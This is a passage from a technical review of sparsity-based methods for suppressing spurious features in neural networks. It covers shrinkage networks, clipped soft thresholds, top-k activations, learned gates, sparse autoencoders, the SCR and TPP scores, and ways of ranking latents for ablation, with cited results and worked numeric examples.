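| Network | With added noise | Without added noise |
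|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 77.6% | 96.7% |
| Residual network | 86.3% | 99.5% |
| Shrinkage network, shared cut-off | 88.6% | 99.7% |
| Shrinkage network, one cut-off per channel | 89.6% | 99.7% |

With a separate threshold for each channel, the shrinkage network beat the residual network by 3.3 percentage points on noisy signals and by 0.2 points on the original ones. This pattern fits the claim that the thresholds remove noise. However, the shrinkage network also contains small networks that compute the factors, which the residual network lacks. Squeeze-and-excitation networks use a similar small network to rescale channels without a threshold, but the experiment did not include one, so the size of thresholding's contribution is unknown. The shrinkage network also took about 50% longer to train.

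Later variants mostly address noise too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis Using Improved Deep Residual Shrinkage Networks*, replaced the soft threshold with leaky thresholding. *Deep Residual Shrinkage Networks for EMG-based Gesture Identification* (2022) applies the original design to electrical signals from muscles. *Redundant feature screening method for human activity recognition* (2025) warns that a deep network with many thresholding modules will almost inevitably lose useful features, so it places them only between groups of layers. This is plausible given the soft threshold's bias, since each additional module shrinks the activations that the previous one kept.

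### Why sparse networks can fail to train

Using a soft threshold as the activation function throughout a deep network can prevent it from training. Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, attribute this failure to the network's random initial weights.

In a wide layer with random weights, each unit adds up many small random contributions. The numbers that enter the activation function therefore follow an approximately normal distribution around zero. Its variance, $q$, changes from one layer to the next according to

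$$q_{l} = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\, z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and $z$ is a standard normal variable. The developer chooses $\sigma_w^2$, which is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width of the layer, and $\sigma_b^2$, the variance of the added constants. A very deep network needs $q$ to stay close to a fixed value $q^*$. It also needs small differences between inputs to pass through the layers without dying out or exploding, which requires

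$$\sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\, z)^2\big] = 1 .$$

For a shifted ReLU or a soft threshold, the slope $\phi'$ is 1 for active units and 0 for the rest. The expectation is then the share of active units, $1 - s$, where $s$ is the sparsity. To compensate for the inactive units, the developer has to use larger weights, with $\sigma_w^2 = 1/(1-s)$, or about 6.7 at 85% sparsity.

The weights compensate for the inactive units correctly only while 85% of units output zero. If random variation pushes the variance $q$ above $q^*$, more units exceed the cut-off, and the stronger signal pushes still more units over it in the next layer. Once the signal is so strong that almost every unit clears a soft threshold, each layer multiplies the variance by nearly 6.7. Price and colleagues prove that, with both functions, a variance slightly below $q^*$ returns to it, while one slightly above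 moves away. The ordinary ReLU avoids the problem because half of its units are active whatever the variance.

Their remedy is to clip large activations at a limit $m$, which turns the soft threshold into

$$\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\min\big(\max(|x| - \tau,\, 0),\; m\big).$$

Once a unit's output reaches the limit, a stronger input no longer raises it. A suitable limit therefore weakens the feedback enough that small deviations from $q^*$ decay to zero.

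Clipping also makes very strong features less dominant. With the cut-off and the limit both set to 1, the activations from the earlier example, (4.0, 1.5, 0.9, −0.4), become (1.0, 0.5, 0, 0). This reduces the shortcut from 4.0 to 1.0. But the classifier that subtracts the second and third activations from the first still gets a positive score, 0.5, and so still misclassifies the landbird as a waterbird.

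Price and colleagues trained 100-layer networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 50-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. For the clipped functions, the table shows the best result from the three clipping limits tested.

| Activation function | Intended sparsity | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
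| ReLU | 50% | 94% | 70% |
| Shifted ReLU | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Soft threshold | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Clipped shifted ReLU | 70% | 93% | 70% |
| Clipped shifted ReLU | 85% | 94% | 66% |
| Clipped soft threshold | 70% | 94% | 68% |
| Clipped soft threshold | 85% | 93% | 63% |

In the clipped networks that trained well, sparsity on test images stayed close to the intended level, but the limit needs careful tuning. At 85% sparsity, the clipped shifted ReLU averaged 94% accuracy on MNIST with a limit of 1.17, but 78% with 0.81 and 28% with 1.74. A low limit restricts what the network can represent, and a high one lets the instability return. The CIFAR-10 figures come from single runs, and the networks were built to test the theory rather than to reach high accuracy.

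Shrinkage networks train even though they use soft thresholds without clipping. Price and colleagues leave networks with skip connections to future work, but the shrinkage network's design suggests two reasons why it trains. Its cut-off is proportional to the average activation, so if the proportionality factor stays the same, doubling every activation doubles the cut-off and leaves the same units active. It also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, preventing the variance from growing layer by layer.

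### Top-k activations and learned gates

Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, trained a 28-layer residual network with top-k activations, varying the number of active units during training. Each activation layer applies a ReLU and keeps only the largest activations across all channels and positions. Training starts with every activation allowed, and the permitted share falls after each pass through the data. When training accuracy drops too far, the share returns to 100% and the cycle begins again.

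Wang tried two schedules on CIFAR-10, lowering the permitted share on each pass by either one percentage point or 2% of its current value. The second would leave about 36% after 50 passes without a reset. The two schedules reached test accuracies of 87.97% and 88.02%, compared with 86.9% for the same network without the constraint. Each figure is the highest test accuracy at any point in a single training run, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

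Both schedules reached their best accuracy after the permitted share had risen back to a fairly high level, rather than during compression. Wang concludes that a sparser network does not simply generalise better, and that alternating between sparse and dense phases may be what helps. He notes that many activations in a ReLU network are zero even without the constraint, so the permitted share can overstate how much the constraint removes.

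Other networks learn gates that have their own weights, as in gated autoencoders. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) adds such gates to a language model, so that a fixed number of neurons and attention units stay on. In *Switchable Activation Networks* (Ale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each unit $i$ has a gate probability $p_i$. During training, the network multiplies the unit's activation by $p_i$. When the network is in use, units with $p_i$ of at least 0.5 stay fully on, and the rest output zero. Training also penalizes the sum of the probabilities to turn more units off. This penalty starts after a delay and grows gradually, so that the network can first learn useful features.

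Soft gates can make a sparse network look better than it is. A gate with a probability of 0.1 reduces a channel to a tenth of its size, but the next batch normalisation layer can scale it back up, so later layers receive almost the same information as before. Ale and colleagues warn that accuracy can look nearly perfect even when very few gates exceed 0.5. Testing with hard gates sets the channel to zero and shows the actual loss of accuracy. Hard gates also change the mean and spread of the activations, so the developer has to recompute the batch normalisation statistics on sample data before testing.

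On MNIST, the share of active units fell to 3% over 100 training passes, while training and validation accuracy stayed near 100%. With two larger image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, the training loss rose briefly when the penalty began, but the validation loss stayed low. The comparison with channel pruning, which removes whole channels after training, is more informative because it removes units instead of only scaling them down. After five more training passes, the gated networks kept more than 90% accuracy at the strongest compression levels. Pruned networks limited to 5% of the original computation reached 16.1% accuracy with VGG16 and 10.0% with ResNet50.

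How much untargeted sparsity reduces overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task and the method. On MNIST, 85% to 97% of activations can be zero with little or no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Price and colleagues' networks lost no accuracy at 70% sparsity but about four points at 85%. The results from the gated networks suggest that a network can adapt to much stronger compression if it learns which units to keep.

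### Whether these methods remove shortcuts

Minghang Zhao suggests that a shrinkage network may zero irrelevant objects in photographs, and imagines five pictures of dogs, each also showing one other animal (a mouse, a goose, a chicken, a donkey or a duck). These other animals are noise that doesn't help to predict "dog", so training favors suppressing them. But if every dog wore a lead and no cat did, the lead would predict the label, and training would favor keeping this shortcut.

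This conflict appears in the update rule for Ale and colleagues' gates. Training turns a gate up if its unit lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose each active unit adds a penalty of 0.1. A background unit alone lowers the training loss by 0.50, for a net benefit of 0.40. Three units for beak, plumage and feet together lower it by 0.55, for a net benefit of 0.25. If adding the bird units to the background unit lowers the loss only slightly further, keeping only the background unit is best. A sparsity penalty can thus strengthen a shortcut that replaces several more reliable features.

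Overall accuracy can't show whether this has happened. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making a model larger can improve its average error while worsening its error on minority groups. Changing a few neurons can also affect the groups very differently. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports experiments on Waterbirds that disturbed the neurons with the largest magnitudes or gradients, rather than using thresholds. In one setting, disturbing a single neuron lowered training accuracy by 8.9 and 6.1 points on the two minority groups, while accuracy rose by 1.3 points on one majority group and fell by 0.2 on the other.

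The studies of shrinkage networks, clipped thresholds, top-k activations and switchable gates described above provide evidence about noise, training stability and average accuracy, but none reports worst-group accuracy.

The closest test of a shortcut concerns texture. Image classifiers often recognise an object by its surface texture instead of its shape, and fail when the texture changes. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) added a top-k layer to ResNet-18, a small residual network. Within each channel, the layer keeps the 20% of positions with the largest absolute activations. They trained the network three times on each of two sets of ten ImageNet categories, then tested it on ordinary photographs and on versions of those photographs with the texture of unrelated images.

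| Test images | Without top-k | With top-k |
|---|---|---|
| First set, ordinary | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| First set, changed texture | 49.3% | 55.4% |
| Second set, ordinary | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Second set, changed texture | 52.4% | 59.7% |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points on the altered images without falling on ordinary ones. The networks still lost 34 and 24 points when the texture changed, so they continued to depend heavily on texture.

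Li and colleagues also investigated why top-k helped by generating images to match the activations of a trained VGG16 network, once with all activations and once without the strongest. Without the strongest activations, the images lost most of their structure and kept mainly texture. Texture is therefore an unwanted feature with weak activations in these networks, so top-k removes much of it. They then replaced the surviving values in each channel with their average. Accuracy on the altered images stayed at or above that of the unmodified network, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 84.9% and 75.5%. The positions of the strong activations therefore carry much of the shape information, while their exact values still help with ordinary images.

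Other untargeted constraints can help minority groups without setting activations to zero. In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) penalise two norms of the last layer's activations and report better group robustness. Penalising one of them, the nuclear norm, encourages the activations to vary in fewer independent directions. This result is some evidence for untargeted methods in general, but it does not show that a threshold would have the same effect. *REST* (2023) trains a network with sparse weights, but it also counts examples from minority groups more heavily, which provides information that sparsity alone does not.

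The shape of the activation function can influence which feature a network learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments on images that combine a tile from MNIST with one from CIFAR. Networks with ReLUs were prone to shortcut learning. The researchers optimised one activation function on a validation set built to favour the MNIST tile and another on a set built to favour the CIFAR tile. Each function moved learning towards the tile its validation set favoured, but neither completely prevented shortcut learning.

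## Separating mixed features with a sparse autoencoder

The thresholds in the previous section act on a network's own units, most of which carry several features. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) more often carry one feature each, so a developer can delete one feature and leave most of the others in place.

### Why latents are easier to remove than neurons

In the earlier toy layer, zeroing the second unit to remove the water also erased the webbed feet. The layer stored "long beak" along (1, 0), "water in the background" along (0.6, 0.8) and "webbed feet" along (0, 1), so a photograph with water and webbed feet, each at strength 1, produces the activations (0.6, 1.8). An ideal SAE has one latent for each of the three directions. For this photograph, the water and webbed feet latents are 1 and the beak latent is 0. Zeroing the water latent subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the activations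 and leaves (0, 1), the activations for webbed feet alone.

The SAE has to infer which features are present from two numbers, but different combinations of features can produce the same two numbers. A beak at strength 0.6 and webbed feet at 1.8 would also produce (0.6, 1.8). Both descriptions use two latents, but the correct one has an L1 norm of 2 and the other has 2.4, so an L1 penalty favours the correct one. In general, the sparsest description is a good guess but can be wrong.

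Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, compared ablating neurons with ablating SAE latents on biographies of professors and nurses. Ablating the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 75.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 41.5% after ablation. Ablating SAE latents gave 88.5% overall and 76.0% on the worst group. In both cases, they tried removing between 1 and 200 units.

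Features that often occur together are harder to separate. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial activations with known features. As correlations grew stronger, most SAE designs reconstructed the activations better but scored worse on one test of detecting the true features. This fits earlier findings that SAEs can improve their reconstructions by mixing correlated features in one latent. Shortcuts are by definition correlated with wanted features in the classifier's training data, so it helps to train the SAE on broader data where the correlation is weaker.

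### The training loss and the place of the threshold

In the notation used earlier, the original SAE design minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction of the activations $a$, and $z$ holds the activations of the latents.

This loss has a loophole. Dividing a latent's activation by 100 and making its direction 100 times longer leaves the reconstruction unchanged but nearly eliminates the latent's penalty. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes two ways to prevent this. Developers can rescale every direction to length one after each training step, or multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

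The penalty also causes shrinkage, for the same reason the soft threshold does. If only one latent is active and its direction has length one, the activation that minimizes the loss is $\lambda/2$ below the feature's true strength. Later designs avoid this by changing the threshold, the penalty or both.

| Design | Where the cut-off lies | What makes the latents sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | At zero, after adding a learned constant | L1 penalty on activations |
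| Gated | At zero, in a separate on/off calculation | L1 penalty on the gate's values |
| JumpReLU | At a learned value for each latent | L0 penalty |
| Top-k | Just below the $k$-th largest value for each input | Fixed number of active latents |
| Batch top-k | At one value for the whole batch | Fixed average number of active latents |

Suppose one input gives the values (5, 4, 3), another gives (2, 1, 0.5), and $k$ is 2. Top-k keeps 5 and 4 from the first input and 2 and 1 from the second. Batch top-k keeps the four largest values across both inputs, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. After training, a single JumpReLU threshold replaces batch top-k selection. This threshold comes from statistics of the training batches, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes.

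Two further designs change the loss without changing the threshold. Matryoshka SAEs keep the batch top-k selection but train nested groups of latents, so that each group can reconstruct the activations without the rest (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026)). Because the smallest group has few latents to cover the input, it is encouraged to learn general features. P-annealing starts from an ordinary ReLU SAE and gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one that comes closer to counting active latents. Brzozowski and Chung note that the finished model has the same architecture as a ReLU SAE. A developer can therefore reduce shrinkage by changing only the penalty.

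### A direct test of shrinkage

If an SAE's activations are too low, raising them should improve its reconstructions. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this on a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The model represents 22 of the features well and drops the other 10. Bal trained an L1 SAE and a top-k SAE on the compressed activations, each with 128 latents, about four of them active per input.

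Bal recorded which latents each SAE activated on 5,000 new inputs. He then kept that selection and the latents' directions fixed, and adjusted only their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error.

| | Reconstruction error removed | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| Top-k | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The change in strength is better evidence of shrinkage than the drop in error. The top-k SAE's error also fell considerably, because no encoder computes the best strengths for every input, but its corrections raised strengths about as much as they lowered them. The L1 SAE's corrections raised strengths on average, as expected from its penalty.

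The L1 SAE may have used latents that were well suited to reconstruction. Before the adjustment, its average error was 0.0143, compared with 0.0106 for top-k. If the percentages in the table applied to these averages, the adjusted errors would be about 0.0013 for the L1 SAE and 0.0037 for top-k. However, top-k learned the true features more reliably. In all three training runs, it had a latent closely aligned with each of the 22 features, while the L1 SAE had one for 77% of them on average.

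Shrinkage also affects removal. If the correct strength is 22.5% above the recorded one, zeroing the latent subtracts only about 82% of the feature, and the other 18% stays in the reconstruction error. That remainder is discarded if the later layers receive only the edited reconstruction, but it stays in the activations if the developer adds the error back to preserve other information.

The toy model also shows why better reconstruction can make removal harder. With 13 active latents instead of 4, the top-k SAE's error fell from 0.0106 to 0.0003, but the share of features with a closely aligned latent fell from 100% to 11%. More active latents give the SAE more ways to combine directions that don't match individual features.

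Ablating a latent may not remove a feature even when their directions align. For 2 of the 22 features, the closest latent in the four-latent top-k SAE never activated when the feature was present. The toy model had stored these features in pairs with opposite directions. Since latents can't be negative, the latent activated for only one feature of the pair, and ablating it had no effect on the other. Developers should check that a latent activates on the unwanted feature before relying on its direction.

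### Scoring the removal of a feature

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned the biographies experiment of Marks and colleagues into spurious correlation removal (SCR), a score for comparing SAEs. They train the same kind of biased classifier, zero a fixed number of latents that carry the unwanted signal, and test the classifier on the balanced set without retraining it.

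To find those latents, they rank them by their effect on a classifier. One version uses the biased classifier and asks a language model to discard latents related to profession, so that only unrelated ones are ablated. The other uses a second classifier that predicts gender and needs no language model. The score is

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} ,$$

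where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the wanted label. A score of 1 means that ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 0 means that it recovered none.

For example, in Muhamed and colleagues' results, accuracy rose from 61.9% before ablation to 88.5% afterwards, and their oracle reached 93.0%. The score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The same formula gives 0.44 for neurons.

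SCR measures how well an SAE separates two concepts, regardless of which one a developer would want to remove. In Pythia-70M, the classifier relied mostly on gender. In the best case, ablating gender latents raised accuracy on profession from 72% to 91% and lowered accuracy on gender from 77% to 52%, which is close to guessing. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model from Google, the classifier relied mostly on profession, so the researchers ablated profession latents instead, and accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83%.

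Since SCR needs a dataset with two correlated labels, Karvonen and colleagues also introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which works with any dataset of several classes. They train one classifier, or probe, to detect each class, then zero the latents that matter most to one probe and test all of them. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after zeroing the latents chosen for class $i$. In the form that *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses, the score is

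$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i = j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) .$$

If the targeted probes lose 25 percentage points on average and the other probes lose 3, TPP is 0.22. The 2024 version compared the largest changes instead of the averages. The newer procedure also adds the original reconstruction error back after ablation, so that the intervention changes only the chosen latents. The 2024 experiments instead applied the classifier directly to the SAE's output.

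Both scores use zero-ablation because it is a demanding test. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that pushing a few important latents to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even if many other latents carry the same concept. Zeroing removes the concept only if the developer has found all the latents that carry it.

### Which designs remove features best

In the 2024 experiments on Gemma-2-2B, top-k and JumpReLU SAEs beat L1 SAEs on both scores. SCR was highest for SAEs with 20 to 100 active latents per input and fell with fewer or more. The SCR results were similar on Pythia-70M and on a second dataset of product reviews, where the two concepts were the product category and the reviewer's rating.

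This comparison is between whole SAE designs, so it can't show how much the threshold contributed. Karvonen and colleagues trained the L1 and top-k SAEs themselves on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), but took the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a published collection with its own training procedure. Their losses also differ. Top-k SAEs have no L1 penalty to shrink their activations, and they are usually trained with an extra loss to revive latents that have stopped activating. Any of these differences could affect how well the latents separate gender from profession.

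A cleaner test is to change the threshold of an already trained SAE. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov et al., 2025) trained a top-k SAE with 64 active latents, then ran it with a fixed cut-off set to keep an average of 64 latents active. Explained variance fell only from 85.77% to 85.11%. For a batch top-k SAE, the same change raised it by 0.13 percentage points. After training, how the largest latents are selected therefore matters little for reconstruction. However, both rules are hard thresholds, and the experiment did not measure feature removal.

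*SAEBench* compares designs more consistently. It covers more than 200 SAEs in seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, all trained with the same software on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstructions but the best SCR and TPP scores, and their advantage on those scores grew with the number of latents. Matryoshka and batch top-k SAEs select latents in the same way, so the difference between them can't come from the threshold and more likely comes from the nested training loss.

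Brzozowski and Chung also improved SCR without a new threshold. They noticed that many latents in ordinary SAEs have very different encoder and decoder directions. They constrained the inner product of each latent's two directions to be 1, so adding one unit of the decoder direction to the activations raises the latent's input by one. With 65,000 latents, this raised SCR at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better up to about 110 active latents, and the constrained version was better above that.

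All these rankings depend on SCR and TPP, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either score to evaluate SAEs, partly because they are noisy. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 10 latents ablated, SCR averaged 0.17, and two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.03 for a single comparison to be reliable. With 50 latents ablated, TPP averaged 0.09, and the difference would have to be at least 0.08.

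SCR and TPP can also get worse as an SAE improves. When Chanin ablated 500 latents, both scores fell during training. With 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs tested. Karvonen and colleagues had found that both scores rose on average during training, but they also found that a randomly initialised L1 SAE did relatively well on TPP without the language-model filter.

Chanin's strongest evidence comes from artificial activations with known features. When Chanin ablated 10 latents, an SAE that perfectly represented its share of these features got a lower SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The table shows each score's correlation with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true features.

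| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

When 50 latents were ablated, as in the 2024 experiments on Gemma, SCR's correlation with quality was −0.31. TPP's correlations look better at 100 and 500 latents, but TPP correlated even more strongly with quality on features that the SAEs were too small to represent. A valid score should show no correlation on those features.

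The claim that top-k and JumpReLU SAEs are better at removing features therefore has weak support, as does the ranking of Matryoshka SAEs. The audit gives no reason to doubt accuracy measured directly on a corrected classifier. Muhamed and colleagues' classifier improved from 61.9% to 88.5%, though that gain may not reflect the SAE's general quality. A developer choosing between SAEs should compare them on the actual task, including the worst group, using several seeds.

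That comparison should include methods without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives were about as good as SAEs at identifying spurious correlations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can score well on standard measures without capturing meaningful structure. According to Chanin, the paper's baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on several of those measures, including a test of editing the model's behaviour.

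### Specialised autoencoders for rare features

An SAE trained on general text may have no latent for a rare feature, because representing it hardly reduces the average error. Muhamed and colleagues cite an estimate that an SAE may need a billion latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They propose fine-tuning an existing SAE on text from the relevant subject instead of making it larger.

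For the biographies, they started with five examples and used a search model to find 8 million tokens of similar text in the language model's training data. They then fine-tuned their SAEs for one pass over this text. To simulate an SAE that lacks relevant features, they also cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their width, keeping only the first 4,096 latents, and fine-tuned those. The SCR scores in the table are calculated from their reported accuracies.

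| SAEs used for ablation | Profession accuracy | Worst group | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% | 0 |
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 0.86 |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% | 0.91 |
| General, cut to an eighth | 80.5% | 48.6% | 0.60 |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 89.6% | 78.8% | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy by only 1.7 points, but worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points. SCR is based on average accuracy, so it barely reflects the worst-group improvement. Fine-tuning also offset most of the disadvantage of using a narrower autoencoder.

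At full width, much of the advantage of specialised SAEs disappears if the developer retrains the classifier after the ablation. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.5% with the specialised SAEs and 89.0% with the general ones. At an eighth of the width, the figures after retraining were 88.5% and 57.1%. Specialisation is therefore most useful when the developer can't retrain the classifier or when the general SAE is too small.

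Muhamed and colleagues also tried a loss that emphasises the worst-reconstructed examples. For $N$ examples with losses $L_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\,t L_i}\Big) ,$$

which approaches the largest loss as $t$ grows. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, while this loss approaches 5. The resulting latents covered more rare concepts but responded to a broader range of inputs, so they allowed less precise control. This makes the method better suited to detecting rare features than to removing them, and the researchers used the ordinary loss for the biographies.

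### Costs and choices

A developer who edits latents must also decide what to do with the reconstruction error. Balagansky and colleagues' top-k SAE left about 14% of the variance unexplained, even with 65,536 latents. Passing only the reconstruction to the later layers discards any useful information in the error, but adding the error back also restores any part of the unwanted feature it contains.

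Training an SAE also takes a lot of computation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 500 million tokens by default, with 16,384 or 65,536 latents. Balagansky and colleagues trained on a billion tokens and used about 20 days of computation on a single high-end graphics processor, including preliminary experiments. Fine-tuning takes less computation. Muhamed and colleagues' experiments on physics text each took less than 12 hours on four processors.

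Comparing sparsity levels normally requires training a separate SAE for each one, because an ordinary top-k SAE reconstructs poorly if the developer lowers $k$ much after training. Balagansky and colleagues avoid this by training one SAE on the average loss over reconstructions from the strongest latent, the two strongest, and so on up to 128. This SAE matched or beat separately trained top-k and batch top-k SAEs at each level up to 128. Computing the loss at only every eighth level worked equally well.

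The developer must also choose which layers to edit. Karvonen and colleagues compared several options for removing gender from Pythia-70M's biographies classifier. The embedding is the model's initial representation of each token, and the residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| SAE design | Where they ablated latents | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 59% |
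| L1 | Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| L1 | Embedding only | 86% |
| L1 | Layers 0–4 | 84% |
| L1 | Layers 3–4 | 81% |
| L1 | Layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| Top-k | Layer 4, residual stream only | 90% |

Editing only the embedding worked almost as well as editing every location, probably because single words such as "she" reveal gender in these biographies. A shortcut that depends on a combination of words would not be visible in the embedding. The single top-k SAE did better than the whole set of L1 SAEs, which suggests that one good SAE near the classifier can replace many weaker ones. These results come from one classifier and one pair of professions, so the best layer may differ in other settings.

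The best width is also uncertain. A wider SAE can represent rarer features, but it takes more compute to train and may spread an unwanted feature over more latents, all of which the developer has to find. Karvonen and colleagues had to ablate more latents in larger models before the SAEs' scores differed clearly, and they do not settle how many latents a good SAE should use for one concept.

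## Deciding which features to suppress

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, and the developer has to find the few that carry the unwanted feature. Developers usually score every latent and suppress those with the highest scores. Scores based on correlation or probe attribution need examples labelled for the unwanted feature. Scores that estimate a latent's effect on the output don't need those labels, but someone then has to judge which of the influential latents are irrelevant to the task. The same scores also work for neurons.

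### Scores that use labels for the unwanted feature

The simplest score is the Pearson correlation between a latent's activation and the label. Let $s_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the unwanted feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $z_{ij}$ be the activation of latent $j$ on that example. With bars for averages over examples, the correlation is

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_i (z_{ij} - \bar z_j)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_{ij} - \bar z_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}} .$$

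The labelled examples have to include exceptions such as male nurses, or latents for nursing will correlate with gender just as strongly as latents for gender do. Correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a latent activates or whether the model uses it.

Probe attribution takes the latent's strength and direction into account. The developer trains a linear probe on the layer's activations to predict the unwanted feature. If the probe has weights $P$ and latent $j$ has direction $d_j$, Karvonen and colleagues compute

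$$I_j = (d_j \cdot P)\,(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}),$$

where $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on examples with and without the feature. The first factor is how much one unit of the latent adds to the probe's score. The second is close to zero for latents that are equally active in both groups. Because the probe is linear, ablating the latent reduces the difference between the two groups' average probe scores by exactly $I_j$. If the probe reads a later layer than the autoencoder, the developer has to approximate this effect with gradients.

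A gender probe can use a latent that the occupation classifier doesn't use, and ablating that latent won't make the classifier less biased. Using the biased classifier's own weights as $P$ avoids this problem, but latents for profession then score highly too, and someone has to filter them out.

### Estimating the effect on the output

The effect of an ablation is the change it causes in some output $m$, such as the classifier's loss. Measuring it directly takes a separate run for every latent. Marks and colleagues instead use gradients to estimate it for many latents at once. The simplest version is a first-order estimate,

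$$\hat E_j = -z_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} = -z_j\,(d_j \cdot \nabla_a m),$$

where $\nabla_a m$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations. For text, they add up the estimates over all tokens and then average over examples.

This estimate assumes the slope stays the same down to zero. Suppose the output equals the latent's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the activation is 4, the slope there is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but ablation lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between zero and the latent's activation. With ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 3.6, three have a slope of 1, so the estimate is −4 × 0.3 = −1.2. Marks and colleagues found the first-order estimate accurate for most latents but too small in the earliest layers, so they used the ten-point version.

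### Three latents ranked three ways

In this invented example, two photographs show water and two show land. The probe predicts water, and the output $m$ is the classifier's "waterbird" score.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, water photographs | 1, 1 | 6, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Activations, land photographs | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| $d_j \cdot P$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $d_j \cdot \nabla_a m$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
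| **Correlation with water** | **1.00** | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| **Probe attribution** | 0.5 | **2.0** | 0.8 |
| **Estimated effect of ablation** | −0.1 | −0.2 | **−1.5** |

Each score ranks a different latent first. Latent A correlates perfectly with the water but activates only weakly. Latent B contributes most to the probe, but the classifier hardly uses it. Latent C has by far the largest effect on the classifier, but it is also active on one of the land photographs, so it might represent webbed feet. Removing A or B would barely change the classifier, while removing C might delete a useful feature. A developer can shortlist latents by estimated effect, then use labels or human judgement to decide which to remove.

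### Whether scores predict what an intervention does

Suppose two latents always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second. Both correlate equally with the output, yet ablating the first doesn't change it. More data of the same kind can't reveal this difference, because the two latents match on every example. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove more generally that unedited inputs don't determine the effect of an edit that moves activations in a direction in which those inputs never vary. Gradients provide the missing information about the edit's effect.

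They tested how much this matters in four language models, with one autoencoder each, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test them. In one test, they ablated single latents and compared the change in the correct answer's log-probability with two predictions. One was the first-order estimate. The other came from regressing the log-probability on the latent's direction in the last token's activations, which uses the same kind of information as a correlation.

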